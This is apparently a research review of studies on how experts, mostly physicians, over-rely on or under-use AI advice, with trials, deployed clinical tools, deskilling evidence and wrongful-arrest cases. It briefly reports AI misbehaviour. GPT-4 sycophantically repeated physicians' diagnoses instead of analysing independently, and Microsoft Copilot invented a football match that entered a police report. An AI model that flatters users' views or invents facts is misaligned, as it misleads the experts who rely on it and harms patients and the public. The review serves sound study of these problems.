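Links helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one in the four questions that offered them. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, so links can also lead people to trust an answer they haven't checked. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. If an AI cited irrelevant or invented documents, people who don't click would find it just as credible, and people who do click would have no accurate source to correct a wrong answer.

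Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People followed 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, and only three questions had them, so those questions may have differed in other ways. But many participants wrote that they had rejected answers because of contradictions, a warning they would lose if a tool edited every contradiction out of its explanations.

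### Wording a synthesis

None of these experiments tested an automated synthesis of rival hypotheses on the experts who would use it, so any advice on how to write one is extrapolation. The best-supported advice is to separate evidence from inference. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that readers take statements without any sign of uncertainty as confident claims. A sentence such as "In despair at losing his throne, Ludwig fought with Gudden, and both men died" mixes a recorded fact, the two deaths, with two inferences, and a reader could take all three as equally certain.

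A more careful synthesis would separate what the sources contain from what someone has concluded from them. It could report that witnesses described blunt injuries on Gudden's body, with a link to their statements. A separate sentence could add that a fight with Ludwig would explain the injuries, but so would an attack by someone else. A historian can then accept that Gudden was injured without accepting that he fought Ludwig. Any doubt belongs in the sentence about the fight, because a general warning at the end would also apply to the deaths, which nobody disputes.

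The synthesis should also list what it leaves unexplained, which for Ludwig would include the reported seizure and the conflict over whether he drowned. The list should appear next to the conclusion, where a hurried reader will see it. Palod's study of two-sided explanations and Kim's study of contradictions suggest that people follow fewer wrong answers when the problems are visible, though the evidence from each is modest. A short statement of the strongest rival hypothesis, here murder alone, would help for the same reason.

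A list of unexplained observations can't reveal a hypothesis that the tool never evaluated. In the studies of radiologists and blood diseases, the right diagnosis was sometimes missing from the list of diagnoses, and a synthesis that looks complete could make such an omission even harder to notice. The tool could prompt the expert to enter any explanation of their own before it writes the synthesis, and then evaluate that explanation alongside the others.

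These additions would make a synthesis longer, and length can raise readers' confidence. To make room, the person or AI writing it would have to cut the scene-setting and repeated justification that make an account pleasant to read. The argument map result also suggests that a well-organised synthesis could discourage experts from opening its source documents. Researchers could test this by giving historians the same synthesis with or without its list of unexplained observations, planting a false claim in both versions, and recording who opens the source and who finds the error.

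## Experiments on when advice appears and how much effort checking takes

Designers of a tool that combines an expert's opinion with an AI's must decide which comes first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared both orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Their 70 participants were American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that followed detailed instructions from the researchers.

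In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted each case into the system, read its five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps, and then wrote their own answers. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered first, using conventional resources such as Google and medical databases. They then gave the system the case and their answers, read its analysis, and either kept or revised their answers.

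The system could then produce an automated synthesis, a table that listed each diagnosis, who had proposed it (the physician, the AI or both), and a short critique with the evidence for and against it. Unlike Pareschi's synthesis, which would merge rival hypotheses into one account, the table kept them separate and showed where the physician and the AI disagreed.

Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from gave credit for the list of diagnoses, the evidence, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

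| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians first, then the AI | 82% |
| The AI first, then physicians | 85% |
| The AI alone | 87% |

The 75% comes from the AI-second group's own first answers. No physician took a second look at a case without the AI's help, so some of the group's 7-point gain may come from the second look rather than the AI. This problem doesn't affect the AI-first group's gain, but that group's 3-point lead over the AI-second group could easily be due to chance.

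The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). In the AI-second group, physicians' scores on these decisions rose in 36% of cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 8%. All but one of the 12 falls were of a single point out of four, while 29 of the 52 rises were of two points or more. Physicians already had full marks in 61 cases, and scores rose in about three-fifths of the rest.

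The AI-first group may have done better only because its members deferred more to a model that outscores most physicians. Suppose physicians and the AI would disagree in 100 cases, with the AI right in 75 and the physicians right in 25. Suppose also that physicians follow the AI in 80% of these disagreements when they see its answer first and in 60% when they see it second, whether or not it is right. The AI-first group would then get 65 cases right and the AI-second group 55. If the AI were right in only 25 of the 100, the scores would be 35 and 45, and showing the AI's answer first would look like the worse design.

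The trial can't show which order protects physicians better from wrong advice because the researchers, unlike Qazi, didn't plant any errors. The model did make some of its own. For example, it wrongly reported a fever in a patient whose recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F. One physician objected, and its reply acknowledged the mistake, but the trial didn't measure how often physicians missed such errors.

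The experiment also can't show how much the synthesis table contributed, because no comparison group used the AI without it. In addition, the table was optional in the AI-first group, and the system failed to display it in 10% of the AI-second cases. Conversation with the AI seems to have mattered less. A third of the AI-second physicians wrote nothing beyond the required input, yet all of them changed at least one answer after reading the AI's output.

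### The 2024 trial of the unmodified model

Everett and colleagues used the same six cases and scoring system as Goh and colleagues. In Goh's trial, physicians gained only 2 points from GPT-4, although the model did very well alone. Scores for physicians without AI were about the same in both trials, as were scores for the model alone. Everett and colleagues therefore credit the larger gain in their trial to how they set up the collaboration.

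This is plausible, because Goh's physicians had to work out what to ask, while a member of Everett's team showed every participant how to paste in the whole case, and the system replied with a full analysis. But the participants in the later trial also had more practice. By Everett's count, 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial were first-time users of generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. Goh's result was also imprecise. Its confidence interval ran from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8, so the true benefits in the two trials may differ by less than the averages do.

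### When the AI repeats the expert's answer

The system was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. The transcripts led the researchers to doubt that it was doing so, and they checked a sample of 58 cases. Bihorac reports that the overlap in diagnoses was 48% when the AI had seen the physician's three diagnoses and 3% when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

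The sample covered only two of the six written cases, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Everett and colleagues link the gap to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Developers train the models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them.

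This is the reverse of the usual anchoring problem, and it makes agreement less informative. Suppose an AI that has not seen a physician's diagnosis includes it in its list 90% of the time when it is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. Finding the diagnosis on the list then triples the odds that it is right, so a physician who was 50% sure should become 75% sure. If the AI has seen the diagnosis, it might include right ones 96% of the time and wrong ones 80% of the time. Its agreement should then raise the physician's confidence only from 50% to about 55%. The physician sees the same words in both cases and cannot tell which kind of agreement they represent.

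Repetition also left less room for new diagnoses. If the AI repeated all three of the physician's, only two of its five could be new. A second opinion is most useful when it contains something the physician hasn't thought of, such as lupus in the patient with the blood clot.

Software can prevent this copying more reliably than an instruction can. The system could analyse the case in a separate session that never contains the physician's answer, and keep the result hidden until the physician has answered. Another session could then compare the two answers. This design would apply the principle behind linear sequential unmasking to the AI as well as to the expert. Everett and colleagues didn't test this design or measure whether the copying made the AI-second group less accurate.

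### Deciding first, waiting or asking for advice

Asking physicians to answer before they see the AI's advice is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, intuitive judgement and gives people a reason to think. Doctors already use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps with an AI. Some participants had to decide before seeing the advice and could then change their answer, others waited 30 seconds for the advice to appear, and the rest saw it only if they clicked a button.

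The 199 participants, all American online workers, looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. The researchers made up the AI's advice and had it misidentify the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient in those questions.

| Condition | Right ingredient | Same mistake as the AI | Another mistake |
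|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – | – |
| Advice and explanation shown at once | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Advice and explanation with a forcing step | 27% | 48% | 26% |

The forcing steps helped, but they recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over waiting.

The forcing steps also brought no overall gain over immediate advice. Across all the questions, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with a forcing step, 56% with immediate advice and 42% without AI. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people with a forcing step scored about 67%, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice at once. At those rates, forcing steps would raise accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about one time in five. If it were wrong one time in 20, they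 would lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. These are rough estimates from rounded figures, but a hospital with a very accurate tool should not assume that forcing steps will improve its doctors' results.

Forcing steps also take time. A 30-second wait on each of 100 images adds 50 minutes to a working day, unless the radiologist spends that time examining the image. In Everett's trial, the AI-second group took an average of 688 seconds per case, 57 seconds longer than the AI-first group. That difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions.

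*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) summarises earlier findings as a trade-off, in which the steps that reduce over-reliance most are often the ones people find frustrating or cumbersome. Ratings collected by Buçinca and colleagues show a fairly mild trade-off. People found the system more complex with a forcing step (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64 without), but they were almost as willing to use it often (3.62, compared with 3.78). More worryingly, people who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong.

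### Friction without a recommendation

In one experiment on friction by Cabitza's research group at the University of Milano-Bicocca, ten spine specialists and six residents looked for fractured vertebrae in 18 X-rays. After a doctor made a first diagnosis, the system displayed three similar past cases with known diagnoses but did not give its own. Two of the cases supported the doctor's judgement and one contradicted it.

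Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The doctors changed only 16 of 288 diagnoses, correcting 11 mistakes and making five new ones. The specialists accounted for the improvement, but the residents rated the display as more useful.

Because this design withholds the AI's answer, doctors can't copy a wrong recommendation, but they also lose most of the benefit of a right one. In another of the group's experiments, 16 orthopaedic doctors judged X-rays alone, then judged the same X-rays three weeks later with the AI's answer and a map of the regions that had influenced it. Their accuracy rose from 79% to 89%, even though the AI was right only 77% of the time, and the researchers found no sign of automation bias. Doctors who know their subject may therefore lose more than they gain from a tool that withholds its answer. Both experiments were small, and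 the second had no comparison group that read the X-rays twice without the AI.

The group also tried to make doctors doubt the AI. After each recommendation, the system showed two similar X-rays for which it had given the same answer, once correctly and once wrongly. Doctors changed about 4% of their diagnoses, more often for the worse, although the overall loss of accuracy was small and not statistically significant. Because the display always contained one success and one failure, it reminded doctors that the AI could be wrong but gave no indication of whether it was wrong in this case. The traffic lights in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* varied from case to case, which may be why they helped.

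Experts sometimes accept extra work. Eleven radiologists in Switzerland tried two mock-ups, one with a single diagnosis and one with three or four diagnoses and the evidence for each. They rated the two equally easy to use, but most of their other ratings favoured the second, and several considered it worth an extra minute. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the ratings show only that radiologists may accept this kind of extra effort when it resembles how they already work.

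### When checking is worth the effort

People may accept wrong advice because checking it would take almost as long as doing the task themselves. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they expect to gain. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easier.

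Suppose a mistake in a report creates 30 minutes of later work for its author, and the AI is wrong one time in ten. Checking saves an average of 3 minutes per report, so it is worthwhile if it takes 2 minutes but not if it takes 8. If the AI improves until it is wrong one time in 50, checking saves only 0.6 minutes, and even a 2-minute check is no longer worthwhile. An author who checks only when it saves time is behaving sensibly. But in medicine and criminal justice, mistakes mostly harm the patient or suspect, so a level of checking that suits the expert can be far too low for everyone else.

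This is partly why explanations have had such mixed results. A link to a particular inscription makes checking easier because it saves a historian a search through thousands of them. A paragraph about why a scan shows a tumour mainly gives a radiologist more to read, since the radiologist still has to examine the scan.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how a small increase in effort affected 2,784 American online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions that had supposedly come from an AI, and had to mark each figure as correct or incorrect. Half also had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

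That requirement made people accept more of the wrong figures, as the researchers had predicted, but also reject fewer of the right ones. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared in the researchers' statistical model. The abstract presents the result as a warning about cognitive shortcuts. That is fair if the concern is missed errors, but the requirement did no harm if both kinds of mistake matter equally.

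Many systems let a user accept advice with one click but ask for an explanation when the user overrides it. In the Swiss study's single-diagnosis mock-up, for example, radiologists who disagreed with the diagnosis had to state an alternative. Beck's result suggests that such a rule will push people towards acceptance. Asking for a reason in both cases, or before the advice appears, would avoid this imbalance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that asking people why a suggestion might be wrong reduces over-reliance, but it seems to be describing the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, and none of their three designs asked people this.

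People in Beck's experiment caught most errors that were easy to see. They rejected 82% of figures with a mistake such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They rejected only 31% of figures when noticing the error meant applying the definitions at the bottom of the screen. They spent no more time on wrong figures (54 seconds) than on right ones (55 seconds). A reviewer who catches many typing mistakes may seem vigilant while missing most of the errors that take understanding to notice.

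A bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference, though it was only £0.75 and went only to the most accurate tenth of workers. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Workers who had expressed scepticism in a survey a week earlier missed fewer errors than enthusiasts and were more accurate overall. But the experiment favoured the sceptics by giving the AI an unusually high error rate, with four wrong figures among the seven that counted. With a more accurate AI, their habit of rejecting correct figures would reduce their accuracy more.

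The AI's first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no detectable difference to how participants treated the next seven, which goes against the common explanation that automation bias comes from trust built by early correct advice. Dratsch's radiologists may have trusted their fictional product for reasons other than its ten correct suggestions at the start.

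### Reminding doctors who is responsible

If people skip checks because someone else will bear the consequences, making them responsible for the outcome should make them check more. Liu and Wu (2026) tested this with 96 physicians in China in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. The physicians diagnosed ten cases based on questions from the national medical licensing exam. They gave a first diagnosis, saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons, and could revise their own if the two disagreed.

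The four groups of 24 differed in what the system told them about how physicians and the AI's developers would share responsibility.

| Message about responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 0.15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 60% | 0.19 |
| Physician and developers equally responsible | 50% | 0.38 |
| Responsibility prompt when physician and AI disagree | 72% | 0.04 |

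Full responsibility made no detectable difference, so the experiment doesn't support relying on a signature to keep experts attentive. It can't rule out a useful effect either, because the confidence interval runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 10. The low score for equal responsibility could be due to chance. The 12.5-point advantage of prompts at moments of disagreement is less likely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7).

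Such a prompt is an efficient form of friction because it interrupts the physician only when the two diagnoses differ. It therefore can't help when the physician and the AI make the same mistake. It would also rarely appear in a system like Everett's, where the AI tends to repeat the physician's diagnosis.

Physicians who saw the prompts and those in the equal-responsibility group both changed their diagnoses more often than physicians in the other two groups, but the prompted group had the highest accuracy and the equal-responsibility group the lowest. The prompts therefore did not work by making physicians more resistant to advice. Liu and Wu suggest that shared responsibility makes people less vigilant, but they didn't measure how responsible the physicians felt.

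The confidence gap of 0.04 probably compares each physician's average confidence with their average accuracy. It is too small to be an average over individual diagnoses, since more than a quarter of those were wrong and the physicians would have needed almost no confidence in them. Under this measure, a physician who was right in seven cases out of ten and 70% confident in every answer would get a perfect score of 0 without knowing which three answers were wrong.

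The experiment tested sentences about liability, but nobody in it could actually be sued or disciplined, so a real change in the law might have a different effect. Physicians might also start to ignore the prompts after seeing them every day.

### Advice during a consultation

In all of these experiments, people received facts about a case that had already been collected. A doctor seeing a patient has to collect them, and an AI that makes suggestions during the consultation can influence which facts the doctor looks for. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) studied this with 13 family doctors from Madrid. Each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model, drawn from 40 difficult cases. In about half of the consultations, an assistant based on GPT-4o listened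 and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform.

At the end of each consultation, the doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. They included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Their first choice was right in 57.0% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The assistant therefore seems to have helped more with including the right diagnosis than with ranking it first. Consultations with the assistant took about 35 seconds (10.7%) longer on average. Doctors working without the assistant had no reference books or internet, so the benefit in an ordinary clinic would probably be smaller. The authors' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

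The researchers also ran the assistant in the background of the unassisted consultations, where the doctors couldn't see it. This let them estimate how often doctors would have made the AI's mistake anyway, an estimate most studies of over-reliance lack. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if the doctor could see the suggestion, and in 19 of 47 (40%) if not. Most of the agreement with wrong advice would therefore have occurred without it. The remaining difference was 17 percentage points after adjustment (confidence interval −3 to 37), which could be due to chance.

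Some of that shared error may come from the conversation. The assistant received only the doctor's questions and the patient's replies, not the case file. A doctor who suspects a stomach problem will ask mostly about the stomach, and an AI given only those answers is likely to suggest a stomach problem too. Its opinion would then depend on the doctor's hypothesis even if the doctor never stated it, and a separate session would not fix this.

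Cusacovich and colleagues report that the assistant raised accuracy most in the hardest quarter of cases, by 44 points, and lowered it by 8 points in the easiest quarter. Both figures probably exaggerate the contrast, because the researchers ranked the cases by how well the unassisted doctors had done on them. A case could count as hard because a few of those doctors happened to miss it, and the assisted doctors would then look better in comparison even if the assistant had no effect.

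The suggested questions might matter more than the suggested diagnoses, because a good question can bring out a symptom that would otherwise go unmentioned. The experiment tested both together. Researchers could separate their effects by giving one group of doctors only the questions and another only the diagnoses, then counting how many of the important facts in each case the doctors uncovered.

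## Evidence from tools in daily use, surveys and case reports

Once a tool is in daily use, researchers rarely have verified correct answers or a record of what the expert thought before consulting the tool. They have to infer the tool's influence from notes, clicks and what later happens to patients.

PreA is a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of PreA with 2,069 patients and carers and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. The researchers randomly assigned people to use PreA alone, use it with a helper, or see the specialist without it. After a session of about three and a half minutes, PreA wrote a report with the patient's history, suggested tests, and one to three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each. Specialists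 spent an average of 15 seconds reading it. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes when patients had used PreA alone and 4.4 minutes without it.

### Why unchanged notes don't prove independent judgement

Tao and colleagues tested whether the specialists were simply adopting the chatbot's conclusions by training a program to predict, from a doctor's notes, whether the patient had used PreA. The program's F1 score, which combines the share of its "used PreA" predictions that were right with the share of PreA users' notes it identified, was 0.57. Tossing a coin would have scored about the same, because about two thirds of the notes came from patients who had used PreA. The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments in the notes also didn't differ significantly between groups. Tao and colleagues call the program's failure "compelling evidence" against direct adoption of the chatbot's content.

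The analysis is good evidence that doctors did not copy the text, but the design had already made copying difficult, because doctors read the report on the patient's phone and could not paste it into the hospital's records. If a doctor read "gastritis" on the phone and typed it into the notes, the program would have found nothing unusual. Counting diagnoses can't reveal this either, since right and wrong diagnoses are counted the same way. If PreA had led doctors to accept a wrong diagnosis in one case out of 20, about 29 of the 576 notes from its users would have been wrong, but each would have looked like an ordinary note.

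PreA's reports and the doctors' notes agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in at most 5.7%. In the rest, the doctor had written nothing to compare. When doctors recorded a diagnosis, it matched PreA's more than nine times out of ten. The researchers could have hidden the report in some consultations, as Cusacovich and colleagues did with their assistant's suggestions, to find out how often doctors would have reached the same diagnosis without it.

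### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In 2024, Penda added a button to its electronic records that let clinicians ask GPT-4o for advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 consultations in which a clinician had requested the most detailed form of advice (*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, 2026).

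The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 consultations (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations (58%) appeared at least partly in the final notes. In 118 consultations, the clinician used the AI's advice to remove all or part of a risk in the original notes. According to the paper, this was 22% of the times the AI gave beneficial advice, and clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice.

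Inertia could explain some of this difference. In 62% of consultations, the clinician made no changes in response to the advice. When the researchers re-examined the cases with major safety concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who changes nothing appears to have followed harmful advice in such a case, but to have ignored the advice when it was good. The false reassurance is still a problem, but it is closer to an omission error than to a doctor abandoning a sound plan. Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

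Penda then rebuilt the tool so that clinicians no longer had to ask for help. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes the new version, which sends the notes to the model whenever a clinician moves out of certain fields in the record. The model returns a green, yellow or red signal. Only red opens a window that clinicians must acknowledge, though they can then leave their decision unchanged. The tool therefore interrupts clinicians mainly when the model flags a possible serious error.

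The developers needed several attempts to get the timing of the alerts right. An early version checked the case when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The developers also had to relax the standard for a complete medical history, because the stricter one triggered so many red alerts that clinicians would have learned to ignore them.

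In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to about half of the clinicians at 15 clinics and ran it invisibly for the others. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so seeing the alerts made little difference. Penda made the software faster, coached the clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who did not.

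Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of the notes. In the main part of the study, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group, a drop of about 5.5 percentage points from a starting rate of about 34.5%. In the first month, before the coaching, the reduction was 6% and could have been due to chance. This suggests the coaching mattered, although the software also improved. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

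The ratings also show how far a clinician could trust each colour.

| Final signal | Notes with a diagnostic error | Notes with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The signals were informative, but a third of the treatment plans with a green signal still contained an error that the physicians considered clinically meaningful. The developers had added a green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether a warning would appear. The tick saves time, but it could encourage omission errors if clinicians take it as approval. The study didn't measure whether clinicians checked less after seeing it.

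The share of visits whose first signal was red also fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but hardly changed in the other group. Those with the tool may have learned to avoid common mistakes, as the researchers believe, or they may have learned what to include in a note so that the model doesn't flag it.

### Better notes and similar outcomes

In the latest trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (June 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the automatic version. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

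Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment matters because the clinics contributed very uneven numbers, with one supplying 585 patients to the control group and 90 to the AI group. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

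An expert panel judged the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes to be better in the AI group, the result headlined in NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). But the panel worked from written records, and clinicians could copy the software's suggestions into them, so some of the improvement may be in the wording rather than the care. PreA's developers had prevented such copying, so its unchanged notes are hard to compare with Penda's better ones.

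The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 918 of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the clinician's choice unjustified in 716 cases. Since it had not approved 82 of the alerts, at least 634 of these cases involved good advice, which the clinician had presumably failed to follow in full. Under-reliance was far more common than over-reliance, at least among red alerts. Unlike in the earlier study, Penda used no extra incentives in this trial, which may be one reason so much good advice had little effect.

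An average can also hide individual successes. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits AI Consult and says that without it the child "would have just gone home". If the child had gone home and seemed well for two weeks, the trial would probably not have recorded a treatment failure, so its main measure could miss some of the cases where the tool helped most.

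### Whether skills fade

AI Consult's effect on first signals suggests that clinicians were learning, but it was measured while they still had the tool. A better test of lost skill is how well people work without the tool. Researchers have run this test in colonoscopy, where doctors examine the bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Detection software marks suspicious areas on the live video.

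A Polish study compared colonoscopies performed without AI assistance in the three months before four centres introduced it and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 examinations after. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, give the decline as 6%, but it was six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate.

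The decline is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). But the AI may not have caused it, because the researchers compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to use the software. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the date of an examination determined whether it included AI. This makes it less likely that doctors saved the software for particular patients, but it doesn't rule out other changes between the periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). A heavier workload, for example, could leave less time for each examination. The doctors might also have become used to waiting for the software's marks, a habit they could perhaps unlearn quickly.

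Later research has not settled the question. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill. The choice of measure may matter. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* used the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a convenient substitute for adenoma detection in Norway's quality register. Much of what the software adds is the detection of very small adenomas. If doctors lose the habit of looking for these, a 5-millimetre threshold could hide the change, although small adenomas are less likely to be dangerous.

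A loss of skill would weaken the usual argument for human review, because a doctor who finds fewer adenomas unaided is less able to notice one that the software has missed. Experts' unaided accuracy would have to be remeasured from time to time, since results from before they used the tool might no longer reflect their current ability.

### What experts report about themselves

Penda's staff were enthusiastic about the first version of AI Consult. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) analysed eight months of usage records and collected the views of 42 staff. Use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits. Clinicians rated 31% of its responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive.

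The physicians who reviewed the same version found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of the consultations they examined. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because most of the ratings concerned shorter forms of advice and clinicians chose which responses to rate. But the difference is large enough to suggest that clinicians often didn't notice harmful advice or didn't consider it bad enough to mark down. A hospital that monitored the tool only through its approval ratings would have seen almost no sign of a problem.

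The staff told Obong'o and colleagues that they used their own knowledge to decide whether to follow a suggestion, and some said they consulted the tool only in complex or unclear cases. This is sensible if clinicians can tell which cases are difficult, but the physicians' review gives reason to doubt that they can. Even among the notes they rated as high quality, the physicians found safety concerns in 14%. Penda's automatic version removes the need to recognise a difficult case, but the clinician still has to decide whether to accept the alert.

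Their views on whether the tool saved time were also mixed. Nine people thought the tool could lengthen consultations, while 13 said it saved them from looking for a colleague to ask. In the later trial of the automatic version, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without AI.

Opinion and measurement also conflicted in the PreA trial. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found PreA useful or very useful for their decisions, and 63 of those named its diagnostic suggestions among the most valuable features. Yet the researchers found no systematic change in the notes. The suggestions may have affected decisions in ways the comparison couldn't detect, or they may only have confirmed what the doctors already thought.

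*Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* (Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven hospital physicians in Germany who had used an AI tool for choosing antibiotics. Most didn't expect to lose their clinical autonomy, and all agreed that AI should not replace doctors as decision-makers. Some nevertheless expected AI to cause automation bias or a loss of skill, and one feared that "people might stop reasoning for themselves".

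A doctor who keeps the authority to decide can still be influenced by an AI. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, every physician who answered before seeing the AI changed at least one answer afterwards. One of the German physicians said a conflicting AI opinion would create uncertainty, while another said it would not lead to self-doubt. The interviews can't show whether either prediction is right. The German study was also mainly a test of the interview questions, with volunteers from two hospitals, so its proportions are weak evidence about physicians in general.

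### Wrongful arrests and invented evidence

After a mistaken face-recognition match, police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for the theft of watches from a Detroit shop in October 2018. They arrested him in front of his family more than a year after the theft and held him for about 30 hours. *The New York Times* reported the case in 2020, and it became the first publicly known wrongful arrest of this kind in the United States.

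The first person who could have prevented the arrest was the state police examiner who searched for a match to a face in the shop's security video. The search returned an old driving-licence photograph of Williams, which the examiner passed on as a lead. The accompanying report included a warning that the photograph was not a positive identification and did not justify an arrest, so the detective had been told what further work was needed.

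The detective then put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him out. The contractor had never seen the thief in person and knew him only from the same video, so this was not independent confirmation. The software had chosen Williams because he resembled the man in that video, and anyone who compared the two was likely to see a resemblance as well. Evidence from another source, such as Williams's whereabouts at the time of the theft, could have cleared him before the arrest.

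In a 2024 settlement, Detroit police agreed not to arrest people based solely on a face-recognition result or on a line-up that follows directly from one. This addresses the mistake better than another warning on the report would have.

The second case involved invented text. In October 2025, a safety group in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had given the group an intelligence report that mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United, which had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told a parliamentary committee that the force did not use AI. In January 2026, he wrote to the committee that the error had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

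The person who used Copilot could have found the mistake by looking up the fixture. Whoever approved the report could have asked for a source. The safety group was less able to catch it, because it received the claim as police intelligence and had no obvious reason to suspect a chatbot had produced it. Guildford could have traced the claim to its author before giving evidence to Parliament.

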